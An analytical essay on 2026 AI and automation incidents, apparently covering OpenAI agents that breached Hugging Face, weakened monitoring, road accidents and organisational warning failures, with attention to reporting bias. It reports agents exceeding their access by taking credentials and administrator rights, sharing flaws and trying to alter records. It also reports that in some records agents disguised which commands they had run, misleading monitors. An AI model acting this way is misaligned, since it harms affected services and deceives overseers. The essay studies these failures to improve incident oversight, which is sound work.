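| Medicare, 2026 | Agent inside a government portal | OpenAI's staff; the government once told | OpenAI for the agent, the government for the portal | At least 72 days until the government knew | Access to non-public files |
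| Weakened monitoring, 2026 | Agents running with less oversight | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff | Until staff noticed | Greater exposure to other hazards |
| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Disputed: safeguards that users could bypass | A partner company and the government | Anthropic, under the government's order | Hours from letter to shutdown | Loss of service for customers |

No case in the table produced every loss its operator would have listed. The argument is about possible losses, so this does not refute it. The cases can still test the argument if the records show what else could have happened.

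The Hugging Face case offers the best evidence of this kind. The losses outside OpenAI were mostly disclosures of credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. But OpenAI acknowledges that the agents could also modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. With that access, they could probably have deleted data, interrupted the service or altered files that other people download. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. An analyst would therefore link this hazard to disclosure, corruption and loss of service, even though only disclosure occurred on a serious scale.

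The agents' aim seems to explain the difference. They wanted information about a scoring system, and destroying Hugging Face's service would not have provided it. Agents with the same access but a different aim could have caused other losses. This supports the claim that losing control makes many losses possible, but it also shows that the number of possible losses can be a poor guide to the number that occur.

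The road accidents support a weaker conclusion. Uber's car failed to predict one pedestrian's path in time, but its software continued to detect other objects. The failure lasted a few seconds and exposed only the losses that depended on that prediction.

In most of the cases, detection and control also failed separately. At OpenAI, staff detected the agents' behaviour but left the test running. Waymo's cars signalled that they needed help, but the staff who could give it were busy. Cruise's taxi had full control of its wheels but no correct information about the person beneath it. The Australian government had authority over its portal but did not know about the breach. None of these systems had completely lost both abilities, so the cases provide little evidence of what would happen if one did.

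### Warnings that organisations didn't act on

Several of these organisations had chances to correct the problem long before the accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is normal. It compares AI with older disasters and finds that people often knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept their organisations from acting. The AUC in the title is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and a high AUC is little evidence that the system around the model is safe.

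Organizational conditions that contribute to accidents include a culture in which nobody wants bad news, constant rush, weak internal controls, short-term financial thinking and poor communication. In the *Challenger* disaster, knowledge was scattered among different teams. Overconfidence in the design of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, led operators and regulators to discount incident reports. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. Pilots did not learn of important differences, and fatal crashes followed. Reusing Ariane 4 units in Ariane 5 was a similar mistake.

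The newer cases fit parts of this pattern. Uber seldom reviewed recordings that could have revealed inattentive operators. At Cruise, more than 100 employees had information that did not reach regulators clearly. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board before the leaders of the response understood its importance. In each case, making someone responsible for using the existing information would have helped more than adding a sensor.

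One weakness of this comparison is that Kroll and colleagues choose disasters and then look for what came before them. They also write that the preconditions are common in the information technology industry, where most projects do not end in disaster. If 80 per cent of organisations that suffered a disaster were always in a rush, but so were 75 per cent of those that didn't, rush would be a poor warning sign, however often it appeared in accident reports. To find out which conditions matter most, researchers would have to study similar organisations that had no accidents.

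Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is so new that it needs its own theory of safety. The Hugging Face case only partly supports this view. The failures to share and act on warnings would have been familiar to anyone who had studied *Challenger*. But earlier safety engineers did not have to consider components that found previously unknown flaws in their own enclosure, shared them with hundreds of other components and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Even an organisation with excellent communication would have needed stronger barriers.

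### The incidents that leave no record

Every case in the table became public because somebody noticed it, which makes the record misleading. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a year, and one detects 60 while the other detects 5. A count of reported incidents would make the first company look 12 times as dangerous, although the only difference is that it has better monitoring.

The bias also depends on the kind of loss. A fatal road accident leaves a body, a damaged car and a police report, whereas copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Some harms are not single events. Kroll and colleagues cite a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the US had lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. No single decision would have looked like an accident, and only a comparison across many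 patients could reveal the pattern.

In one of OpenAI's early warnings, responders found the administrator access on 5 July because so many agents were using the service that it had crashed. A smaller or less conspicuous group might have kept the same access without anyone noticing. Investigators therefore tend to learn from incidents that are easy to notice or that harm somebody who reports them.

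Investigators may see only part of a known incident. Hugging Face based its technical timeline on the actions it could recover. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' work, but some communication was missing, and there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the records, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. These were small tests, and METR did not find that the agents had edited the original records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its monitors. This may be compatible with METR's finding about disguised commands, because a log can accurately store a false output. An investigator who trusts that output can still be misled, much as if the log had been altered.

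Publicity can also reduce the evidence available, because a company that publishes a long account of its failures attracts criticism that it could have avoided by not investigating. METR acknowledges that its investigators worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. This concern influenced some judgements about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

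The unreported cases matter most for the argument that a system nobody can govern or monitor carries every identified loss. A system that nobody monitors is the clearest example of lost detection, but also the least likely to produce a report. Most public incidents come from systems in which someone eventually detected the problem and limited the damage. Spectacular accidents are also easier to notice than minor ones, which makes the average incident look worse than it is. Because these biases have opposite effects, a count of published cases can't show how often lost detection leads to many losses.

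METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, The Decoder reports. A log would contain only detected incidents, but companies could estimate how many they missed by planting hazards and measuring the share their monitors catch. If a monitor caught 60 per cent of the planted hazards and recorded 60 real incidents, the true number would be about 100, provided the real hazards were as easy to catch as the planted ones.
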